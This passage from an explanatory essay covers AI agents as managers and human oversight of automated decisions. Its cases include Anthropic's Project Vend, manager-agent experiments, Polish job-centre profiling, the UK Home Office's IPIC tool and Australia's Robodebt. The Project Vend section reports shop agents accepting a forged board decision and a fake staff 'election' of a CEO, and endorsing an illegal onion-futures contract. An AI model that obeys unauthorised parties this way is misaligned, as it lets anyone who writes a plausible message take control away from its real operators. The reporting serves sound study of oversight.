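| Spending on product development | 636 | −79 |

Cash App's gross profit rose by about as much as Block's total adjusted operating income. 24/7 Wall St. attributes the jump in income almost entirely to Cash App's lending, while Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, also mention steady consumer spending. The lending has a cost, since losses on payments and loans grew by 66%. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a one-off tariff refund had added about two percentage points to Square's gross profit growth in the second quarter.

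A better-coordinated company might lend more and build products faster, so some of this growth could be due to the software. But a company that dismisses 40% of its staff will spend less on wages whether or not anything has replaced its managers, and any damage from losing them may take longer than two or three quarters to appear. Block's profit could also rise or fall for many reasons unrelated to coordination. More direct evidence would be how long stalled projects wait for a decision, or how often two teams build the same thing, before and after the change.

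### An AI boss for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic has tested software as a manager in a small office shop. An agent named Claudius, running on Anthropic's model Claude, operated the shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom and at first lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a boss, another agent running on the same underlying model. This agent, named Seymour Cash and given the title of CEO, set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and its rules required CEO approval for all financial decisions.

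Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic doesn't give dollar amounts for these changes, but a shop can easily lose money this way. For example, a shop that granted 80 fewer $2 discounts and 40 more $10 refunds would save $160 and lose $400.

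The shop did begin to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the CEO. By then, newer versions of Claude ran the shop, Claudius could see what it had paid for its stock, its instructions had improved, and Anthropic's staff had grown tired of pressing it for deals. Nobody compared a shop with a CEO to one without, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a more modest one, instructing Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius had previously quoted low prices and optimistic delivery dates. The checks made prices higher and waits longer, but also more realistic. A third agent, Clothius, took over T-shirts and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic partly credits the clear division of roles, which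 let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

The CEO agent was little help when Claudius most needed a second opinion. An engineer asked whether the shop would fix a price in advance for onions in January. Neither agent objected, and the CEO praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds of onions. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The two agents also spent some nights, with nobody watching, exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

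The agents also had trouble telling who was in charge. When Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the CEO, one employee said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO. The people running the project had to restore Seymour Cash as CEO. Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the shop. The reporters forged a board decision suspending the CEO's powers, and the agents accepted it.

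According to Weber, an office carries authority because people recognise the rules for filling it. Seymour Cash, the CEO, had a title and a formal right to approve spending, but Claudius could not reliably check who held the post. Anyone who could write a plausible message could therefore take away the CEO's authority, at least until a human noticed. A company could prevent this particular fraud with ordinary software that accepts approvals from only one account, much as Buzz ties each agent's actions to its own keys.

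### Tests of manager agents

Two studies have compared ways of managing under more controlled conditions. Both used AI models that newer ones have surpassed, so the comparisons between set-ups will stay useful longer than the scores.

In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) built a simulator in which a manager agent runs a project with AI workers and simulated human workers. The agent can split up tasks, assign them, inspect the work and send messages. The 20 projects included a marketing campaign, a contract negotiation and a university's accreditation, and each ran five times with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the manager. The first version of the manager could take only randomly chosen types of action. The second reasoned step by step about what to do next. The third read the plan at the start, assigned every task to the most suitable worker and did nothing more.

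| How GPT-5 managed | Goals achieved (out of 1) | Constraints respected (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random types of action | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Step by step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The manager that never intervened achieved the most, and Masters and colleagues conclude that managing can sometimes do harm. Although the step-by-step manager completed 80% of its planned tasks, much of that work must have done little for the project's goals. It was also slow, averaging 46.9 simulated hours per project, because tasks queued behind others that were waiting for a simulated person. The limit of 100 management actions per project may also have put it at a disadvantage, because it used them one at a time.

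Step-by-step management kept to constraints better than assigning all the work at the start, especially in projects that consisted largely of documents and audits, where it scored 0.58 against 0.42. A company might therefore manage a regulatory filing step by step but assign all the work for a product launch at the start. Results could be better or worse with real employees, who can quietly fix a bad plan or resent the software that sent it.

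The other study, Rui Liu's *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026), gave agents 200 real bugs from open-source software projects and counted a bug as fixed if the project's own tests then passed. It paired an expensive model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a cheap one, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. As manager, the expensive model could only read and write text. It specified what the cheap model, the worker, should look for, wrote a plan from the worker's reports and reviewed the resulting code.

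| Set-up | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Expensive manager directs cheap worker | 62% |
| Expensive model alone | 60% |
| Expensive manager only reviews cheap worker's code | 53% |
| Cheap model alone | 51% |

The cheap model, managed by the expensive one, did about as well as the expensive model working alone. Liu estimates that the pair used about a fifth as much text from the expensive model, though the cheap model processed much more. Review without direction added only two percentage points. This suggests that a supervisor who sees only finished work steps in too late to help much, but other differences may also explain the result. The full procedure gave the cheap model more attempts and more time to explore, and Liu adjusted the review-only version partway through the test.

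When the cheap model managed another copy of itself, the pair fixed 21 of a smaller set of 50 bugs (42%), while the cheap model alone fixed 22 (44%). The safer reading is that management brought no visible benefit and used about five times as much computing. Rui Liu goes further, presenting the result as evidence that structure does harm when the manager is no more capable than the worker, but Liu also found that identical set-ups can differ by ten points on small samples. The manager wrote plausible plans with the wrong diagnosis, and the worker carried them out.

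Fixed procedures mattered here, as they had in Anthropic's shop. In one early run, the manager issued 317 instructions to investigate a single bug and crashed the system. Liu then capped the number at three per round and used ordinary code, rather than the model, to determine when to move from investigation to planning to writing. In a small preliminary test, a manager with direct access to the code tended to conclude wrongly that somebody had already fixed the bug. Without that access, it had to ask the worker.

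### When the supervisor makes the same mistakes

Anthropic observes that Seymour Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius. This is unsurprising because both ran on the same model, so they would share any inclination to please the customer. In Garicano's hierarchy, passing a question up is worth the time because managers and workers know different things. A supervisor that is a copy of its subordinate and has the same information can add little beyond another attempt at the question.

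Having the same model check an agent's work can still help, because some errors are random slips. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 100 of them are wrong. Forty are slips, such as a misread figure, and 60 come from blind spots, such as not knowing that a law applies. A supervisor running the same model catches 80% of the slips but none of the errors from blind spots, or 32 errors in total. A supervisor with different training and information catches 80% of both kinds, or 80 errors.

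| Supervision | Wrong proposals that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Same model | 68 |
| Two supervisors of the same model, one after the other | about 62 |
| Same model, plus a checklist that catches half of the blind-spot errors | 38 |
| Supervisor with different blind spots | 20 |

The second supervisor running the same model stops only six more errors, whereas the checklist stops 30. A checklist can catch more because somebody else wrote it, often after an earlier mistake, so it contains knowledge that the model may lack or fail to use. Anthropic similarly describes procedures as a kind of institutional memory. Separate roles give each agent its own tools and a narrower task, which may prevent errors but won't catch one that both agents are prone to.

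*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Canhui Liu, 2026) uses the term "pseudo-diversity" for groups of agents that appear to deliberate but share the same errors. In Liu's simulation of 8,000 tasks, committees of agents and hierarchies with a manager agent both did worse than a single agent, while agents that worked from a shared record of evidence did better. Such a simulation mostly reflects its author's assumptions about how errors spread and how much is lost at each handover, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

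Canhui Liu also ran a few tasks on real models. With commercial models, a single agent succeeded in all 12 runs, and a chain of agents that planned, solved, reviewed and combined the work succeeded in ten. With two weaker open-source models, the chain succeeded in five of eight runs and the single agent in four. There were too few runs to establish much, but the results are a reason not to assume that adding a reviewer always helps.

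The bug-fixing study doesn't settle the question either. Rui Liu's successful manager was more capable than its worker, but it also came from a different company and was trained differently. Its advantage could have come from greater ability, different blind spots or both. A test could separate these explanations by using the same bugs with a manager that comes from another vendor but is no more capable than the worker.

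A company may have trouble noticing shared errors in its own operations. In the example of 1,000 proposals, a supervisor that uses the same model as the worker approves 968, and one with different blind spots approves 920, assuming neither rejects a sound proposal. Judged only by approval rate, the worker appears to do better work under the first supervisor, although more than three times as many of its errors get through.

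## Does human approval keep the decision in human hands?

Companies and public bodies often require sign-off, a person's formal approval of something that software has proposed or prepared, because a person is unlikely to miss everything that an AI model misses. Sign-off is a real decision only if the reviewer would refuse a bad proposal. To do so, she needs the evidence as well as the software's conclusion, enough time to examine that evidence, and the skill to recognise a mistake. She must also have the power to refuse, and be no worse off for refusing than for agreeing.

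In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), Zheng, Pan and Lan set a similar standard for research teams that include AI. The reviewer should be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation or escalate it. Otherwise, they warn, approval may become ceremonial, and the reviewer may take the blame for results she couldn't control. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) adds training, a clear interface and a reviewer with "fitting intentions".

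If one condition is poorly met, it can greatly reduce the benefit of the others. Suppose software makes 100 wrong proposals. The files show evidence of the mistake in 80% of cases, and the reviewer has time to read half of them. She recognises 80% of the mistakes evident in the files she reads, and refuses 75% of the proposals she recognises as wrong. If these chances are independent, she stops 24 of the 100. Recognising every evident mistake in the files she reads would raise that to 30, while having time to read every file would raise it to 48.

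### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a 24-item questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". The ministry kept the scoring secret until campaigners won a court case, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain how it worked in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* Each answer scored 0 to 8 points, and a higher total supposedly meant that the person was harder to employ. People with more than 22 points went into the second profile, which offered the widest range of help. Those with more than 59 went into the third, which in practice shut them out of most programmes but gave them health insurance without any duty to look for work. About a third of the unemployed were assigned to this profile.

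The software took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. The counsellor could then accept the resulting profile or change it. Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska). Nearly half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so not knowing they could can't be the main reason the rate was so low.

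To change a profile, the counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the screen displayed a warning that the system registered all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the scheme, reports that most counsellors lacked the time to consider the results in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each required answer.

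A low rate of changes could also mean that the profiles were right, but few job centres seem to have thought so. In an official evaluation, 44% called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that counsellors were critical of the software but reluctant to overrule it, and that they worked around it without openly correcting it.

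The workarounds were possible because counsellors asked questions as if they were open-ended and then chose the nearest answer from a list that the unemployed person couldn't see. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. Counsellors might tick "too much competition" for a homeless person, or make sure he ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

Such choices could easily decide which profile a person was given. Someone who said he had no chance of finding work and that the job centre should find it for him got 7 points, while someone who thought he had a chance but needed the centre's support got none. Registering mainly for health insurance added 4 points, and registering for help with finding work added none. A counsellor's reading of two vague replies could therefore move a person from 50 points to 61, and from the profile with the most help to the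 one with the least, without any change appearing in the records.

The 0.58% is therefore a poor measure of how much counsellors influenced the results. But their hidden influence was a weak safeguard, because the unemployed person couldn't correct the answers or appeal against the profile, and a counsellor who chose an answer on a hunch left no explanation for anyone to check. In many offices the computer's result effectively settled the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, attributes such differences to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, whereas earlier research concentrated on the mental limits of individual reviewers. Poland abandoned the scheme in 2019.

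### The Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) on the records of people who may be liable to detention or removal. The tool applies "business rules" to choose cases and recommend what a caseworker should consider next. *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint to the data regulator by the campaign group Privacy International, says these recommendations relate to detaining and removing people and to denying them services and benefits.

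The *Guardian* reported in November 2024, from training manuals that the Home Office had released, that caseworkers who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons. To accept one, they only had to click a button and confirm that the case was up to date on other systems. Privacy International argues that such "design nudges", together with unclear guidance, encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

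The Home Office told the *Guardian* that a caseworker reviews every recommendation and must weigh each case on its merits. It declined to comment on whether the design favours accepting recommendations. Britain's information regulator, ICO (2024), has allowed the department to withhold details of the rules to protect immigration controls, so outsiders can't easily judge how often a recommendation ought to be rejected.

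In a statement that ICO quotes, the Home Office also describes IPIC as a way of "saving staff time to do more value-added activity such as caseworking". On this account, the tool only saves people from searching for the next record to work on. This defence is reasonable if accepting a recommendation only opens a file, which the caseworker then studies before making any decision. IPIC's influence would then come mostly through attention control. The defence is weaker if accepting the recommendation commits the Home Office to a step against someone, because that acceptance is then the main human check on the step.

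Written reasons discourage arbitrary refusals and can reveal a faulty rule, but they cause a problem when they are required only for rejections. Suppose a caseworker handles 60 recommendations a day and has doubts about 12 of them. If a written reason takes five minutes, rejecting all 12 takes her an hour, while accepting them takes almost no time. Requiring reasons for acceptances as well would remove this difference, but it would take another four hours a day.

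A randomised experiment suggests that even a little extra work can weaken human review. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Some had to correct any error they flagged, while others only had to flag it. Those who had to make corrections engaged less with the task and were more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

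### Does better software make reviewers careless?

The best-known evidence of careless reviewing comes from recruitment. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications each, with help from either a better or a worse AI. The recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on each application and were more likely to choose the AI's candidate automatically. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

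In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal also investigates less when her subordinate's proposals improve, but she still ends up better off. The recruiters cut back on checking so much that their results got worse. One plausible reason for the difference is that the principal does the checking and bears the consequences of mistakes, whereas a recruiter does the checking but her employer bears most of the consequences of a bad hire, so the amount of effort that makes sense for her may be too little for the company.

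Dell'Acqua's experiment predates the chatbots that many reviewers now use. A 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI. All could consult a chatbot's advice on six invented patients, but for half of the doctors the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three patients. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for those who received correct advice. Training did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice, but the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect how much correct advice helped the others.

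Both newer experiments support the more modest finding that people often let an AI system's errors through. They don't confirm Dell'Acqua's most surprising result, because neither compares a better AI with a worse one over a whole task. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes mattered more than demographics, and that people sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably.

The recruiters in Jabarian and Henkel's trial are a partial exception, since they spent longer reviewing interviews conducted by AI than those conducted by people. But they received an applicant's answers to assess, while Dell'Acqua's recruiters received a recommendation they could simply accept.

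### When the software is an "employee"

Some companies now give software agents names and job titles. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, studied whether this affects how carefully people check an agent's work. The researchers, from Boston University and the research arm of the consultancy BCG, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation chart or workflow charts. The researchers then invited the managers to take part in an experiment, dated January 2026 in the trial registration (Bedard et al., 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*).

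The analysis covers 813 managers, who each had 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to produce the drafts. They told others that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee reporting to them, and others that they came from Alex, a human employee reporting to them. Managers in the same field received the same documents, whatever they were told.

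Calling the software an employee made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes across all managers, but it did make a difference among those whose organisation charts already included AI agents. The table's right-hand column adds the estimated effect of the label to the average for managers in these organisations who thought they had used a tool.

| Managers with AI agents on their organisation's charts | Draft by an "AI tool" | Draft by an "AI employee" |
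|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the review (F1 score, out of 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The paper's headline figure, a 16% fall in "error catching", is a fall in the F1 score, which also depends on false alarms. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18% fall in errors identified but does not mention that the effect is confined to these organisations.

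Escalation rose by 22 percentage points. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described this to Fortune (2026) as passing the buck and "creating more work for somebody else in the organization". In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Emma Wiles similarly suggests that the managers didn't necessarily think the work was good, but felt that "it's already not my job".

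Yet many of them were right to ask for help. The experiment paid managers for requesting another reviewer if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had found most. In organisations with agents on their charts, the "AI employee" label raised the share of managers who made the right choice by about 17 percentage points. Some may have realised that their own check had been poor. A second reviewer can then correct the decision, but has to do the work that the first was supposed to do.

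The study should be repeated before anyone relies on this result. No more than about 190 of the 813 managers can have worked in organisations with agents on their charts, which leaves roughly 60 for each description of the author. Managers were not randomly assigned to these organisations, which tended to be larger and to have more junior managers in the sample. Wiles and colleagues tested company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI as explanations, but none reproduced the pattern. The evidence for a shift in responsibility is statistically weaker than the evidence on errors and escalation.

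If the effect is real, the five conditions for sign-off are not enough. Managers in both groups had the same documents, time (20 minutes) and freedom to reject a draft, and random assignment should have made their skills similar. They differed in whether they regarded the draft as their own work. The "human employee" label did not lead to a similar drop in accuracy, so supervising someone else's work can't fully explain the drop. Wiles and colleagues suggest that these managers treated the AI employee as neither a tool nor a person, and shifted responsibility to something a company can't discipline.

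### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues more broadly from failures of this kind that the policies can do harm.

He first argues from empirical evidence that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, because they fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong and often make its results worse when they intervene. He then argues that requiring oversight anyway makes it easier for an agency to introduce a flawed tool, because officials can answer the objection that it is inaccurate or unfair by pointing to the person who will check its output. If the tool later causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved its output.

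Polish profiling fits much of this description. The ministry could present the software as advisory because counsellors had the right to change its results, although the arrangements discouraged them from doing so. The VA's contract review is a more doubtful case, because the staff who checked the program's flags may have rejected a large share of them.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public approval. His argument is most persuasive where no realistic amount of time or training would let people catch the errors. Where reviewers fail because they have four minutes per case and must justify every refusal, an agency could also improve their working conditions. But longer interviews and more staff would use up much of the saving that made the software attractive, so a promise of human review is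 suspect if it comes without a budget.

### Where people improve on the software

One American child-welfare service provides some evidence against Green's first step. Its staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. They overrode the tool's recommendation in most cases where the score was wrong, and they were good at catching children whose risk it had underestimated. Their decisions also produced smaller disparities between groups than the algorithm alone would have, because staff relied on more than the score.

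In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how risk scores enter a decision. The workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. This may be a sensible way to divide the work, since a middling score adds little to what workers could learn from the file. It also means that scores have the most influence when they are extreme, and a serious error in an extreme score could be harder to resist.

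In a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts to receive their cases from either a manager or an algorithm. With the algorithm, the share of cases completed on time fell by 5 percentage points. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, which the algorithm did not do. In a separate part of the experiment, suggesting a completion date for a case raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points.

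People can also improve on software that predicts perfectly, if it predicts the wrong thing for the decision. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, makes this argument about software that assigns jobseekers to programmes by their risk of staying unemployed. Suppose there is one place on a course that would reduce one jobseeker's risk from 80% to 78% and another's from 50% to 30%. Software that ranks people by risk would offer the place to the first, but a caseworker who wants the course to do the most good would choose the second, provided she can tell who would benefit more.

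In each of these examples, people know something relevant that the software doesn't use, such as the details of a family's situation or an analyst's experience. Alibaba's supervisors similarly made up for what their agent couldn't do. A reviewer who only rereads the software's summary doesn't have this advantage. But knowledge isn't enough. Polish counsellors met every unemployed person face to face and still hardly ever changed a profile. The managers in Peru made the assignments themselves, so they could use what they knew without overruling anyone.

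This kind of advantage may also be temporary. The Peruvian agency could record each case's complexity and each analyst's experience, and add both to the algorithm. If managers rely on little else, the five-point gap should shrink. They would still have an advantage from knowing things the agency hadn't recorded, such as which analyst is about to go on leave.

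## What is different when a public authority delegates to software?

A public authority needs a legal basis before it can delegate decisions to software, whereas a company can let software assign work if it does so better than the managers. The authority needs this basis because its powers come from legislation, which usually gives each power to the holder of a particular office. That person generally has to consider the individual case and often has to give reasons, and a court may cancel a decision that ignored either duty. The people affected also can't go elsewhere. A café owner who wants a roof over her terrace can't take her plans to another city's permit office, while a jobseeker rejected by one company's software can apply to another company.

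### Powers that belong to an office

An old legal maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, holds that someone with a delegated power may not pass it on. If Parliament gives a minister the power to requisition buildings, courts presume that it did not intend the minister to hand that power to someone else. The presumption does not apply if the law allows delegation, expressly or by implication.

Applied literally, the maxim would make government unworkable, since no minister can read every file. The English Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). An official had requisitioned a food factory during the war, and its owners objected that the Commissioners, who held the power, had never considered the matter themselves. Lord Greene answered that ministers have so many functions that Parliament must expect their officials to carry them out. Under the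 Carltona principle, the law treats a suitable official's decision as the minister's own, so the minister has delegated nothing and still answers to Parliament for the result.

It is doubtful whether the principle can cover software. Lord Greene relied on the minister's responsibility for giving important work to suitably senior officials, and a program has no seniority and can't explain itself to a superior. A government could reply that the official decides and the software is only a tool. This is convincing if the permit officer reads the café owner's file and makes up her own mind, but much less so if she signs whatever the agent drafts.

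Legislation can settle the matter by treating a program's output as an agency's decision, as one Australian law on business names does. But the maxim probably does little to restrict software that only sorts. The law rarely gives anyone in particular the power to set the order in which an office opens its files, so a city can hand that task to an agent without delegating a power that a court would recognise.

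### From the counter to the design team

Automation also changes who exercises discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in two Dutch public services. The officials who once awarded student grants had a great deal of freedom. They knew many of their students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. They also decided that a girl could manage on less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

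The grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officers could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. Later, students entered the data themselves.

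Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. A new system replaced individual judgement with fixed penalties. Cameras recorded the offence, a computer issued the fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis call the older arrangement a street-level bureaucracy, the one with officials at terminals a screen-level bureaucracy, and the fully automated one a system-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, the people who turn legislation into software hold the discretion, because they have to define the legislation's vague terms and connect the databases. The designers of the grants system, for example, had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and a court later rejected their interpretation.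 Designers therefore write rules that apply to everyone, and Bovens and Zouridis regard this work as a form of legislation that parliament should be able to check.

Bovens and Zouridis also recognise benefits. The computer had no information about who had come by car, so this could not affect its decisions. Research they cite found that the legal quality of decisions in comparable agencies rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where it supported only part, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level arrangement may be the worst of the three. The permit office, where an officer signs an agent's drafts, has this arrangement.

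Both Dutch services applied laws with an if/then structure, which are the easiest to automate. Laws that require an official to weigh several interests were much harder to turn into a decision tree. An agent built on a language model reduces that difficulty because it can produce a plausible ruling on whether someone's circumstances are "special". Whoever writes the agent's instructions then influences decisions that earlier designers had to leave to officials, but with less control over each result than a decision tree gives.

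### A letter that was not a decision

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows that it can be hard to tell whether an authority has made a decision. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. The law gave that power to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner. An officer in Hobart could use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

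After speaking to Pintarich and his accountant, the officer keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter and sent it from another site without the officer reading it first. According to the letter, the tax office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 as a "payout figure" that included interest. The sum was only about A$17,000 more than the tax itself. Pintarich's bank lent him money on the basis of the letter, and he paid on time.

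The officer had meant only to let Pintarich pay the tax while the office considered the interest. In May 2015 the office refused to cancel most of the interest and asked for another A$344,604.90. A year later it reduced the amount, partly because the letter had been misleading. Pintarich went to court, arguing that in December 2014 the office had already used its power to cancel interest and could not use it again.

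All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that they drew this test from an earlier immigration case. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. The officer didn't think he could cancel that much, because he wrongly believed his limit was A$75,000. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make people less sure of official letters, but they expected such cases to be rare.

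Justice Kerr dissented. He did not see why the wording of the earlier case should decide this one, since nobody there had doubted that the tribunal had thought about its ruling. He would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practice and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. Kerr reasoned that if the officer had dictated a letter, got it back with a mistake in it and signed it unread, he would still have made a decision, and he saw no difference here. Otherwise an agency could disown a decision by pointing to what its official had privately meant. He also doubted that such mismatches would stay rare as officials came to depend more on automated systems, and wrote that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static".

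In October 2018, the High Court declined to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018). Lian reported that Senator Eric Abetz told the tax office's leaders at a Senate hearing that people ought to be able to rely on letters from government departments.

The ruling is narrower than it may sound. The majority said their test might not suit every issue, and Parliament can set a different rule, as it did in the business names law, which Kerr cites. The tax office also chose not to argue that it had made a decision but that the decision was invalid, though that argument might have been a simpler way to win. Pintarich's lawyers raised contract and estoppel (the rule that can hold someone to a promise others have relied on) only when the appeal judges asked about them, and the court refused to consider either.

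Still, the majority's reasoning is awkward for any office that lets a software agent write to people. Pintarich lost the benefit of a favourable letter because no official had thought about its contents. A person who receives an unfavourable letter might argue on the same grounds that the office has not yet decided her case.

The café owner in the slow queue has less to challenge, since the city hasn't sent her anything. Courts sometimes find that an authority has made a decision without announcing it. In a case the judges discussed, two organisations applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. When the local council gave one a permit, it also refused the other, whether or not anyone at the council saw it that way. But a queue seldom refuses anyone so clearly, and the city could say that it will get to her file eventually.

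### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme to recover overpaid benefits, popularly known as Robodebt. The government intended to send the scheme's letters, but there was a legal problem with the calculation behind them. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, while the tax office's records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The software divided the total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported at the time.

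Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with a steady income, but people who move in and out of work are among those most likely to claim benefits.

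The benefits agency had long treated such mismatches as a reason to look into a case, and its staff could ask the employer for details before claiming any money. Under Robodebt, it wrote to the person asking her to explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or no longer had payslips from several years before, the agency could base a debt on her averaged income. The burden of proof, which should have been the government's, therefore fell on her. Because staff no longer investigated each mismatch, the agency could go from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

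Deanna Amato brought a case with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it could not establish her debt by averaging. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people.

In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that the proposal put to cabinet in 2015 did not mention that averaging in this way would need a change in the law, although government lawyers had advised this in 2014. The software did what its designers had specified, so finding the problem would have required comparing the specification with the law, not testing for programming errors.

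The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way for people to seek review, and a body to monitor and audit such systems. The government accepted this at least in principle, and in November 2024 began a public consultation on what the framework should contain.

### Firms that share in the savings

A government that wants to screen more claims can also hire private firms to do it. In January 2026 Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, launched a model called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The original Medicare programme had seldom required approval before treatment. In six states, technology firms now use AI to help screen requests for a short list of treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and a type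 of keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A provider can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment. The design requires a licensed clinician to decide any refusal.

Medicare pays each WISeR firm a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for measures of quality, so the firm has a financial stake in whether a request is granted. Weber's official, by contrast, draws a fixed salary and earns the same whether she grants a request or refuses it.

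Suppose a firm reviews 1,000 requests for treatments costing $10,000 each, and is paid 15% of the cost of every treatment it refuses. It earns $300,000 if it refuses 200 requests and $375,000 if it refuses 250, even if the extra 50 patients needed the treatment. A quality adjustment would have to cut the firm's payment by more than 20% to make those extra refusals unprofitable. A 10% cut would leave it with $337,500, which is still more than it would earn by refusing 200.

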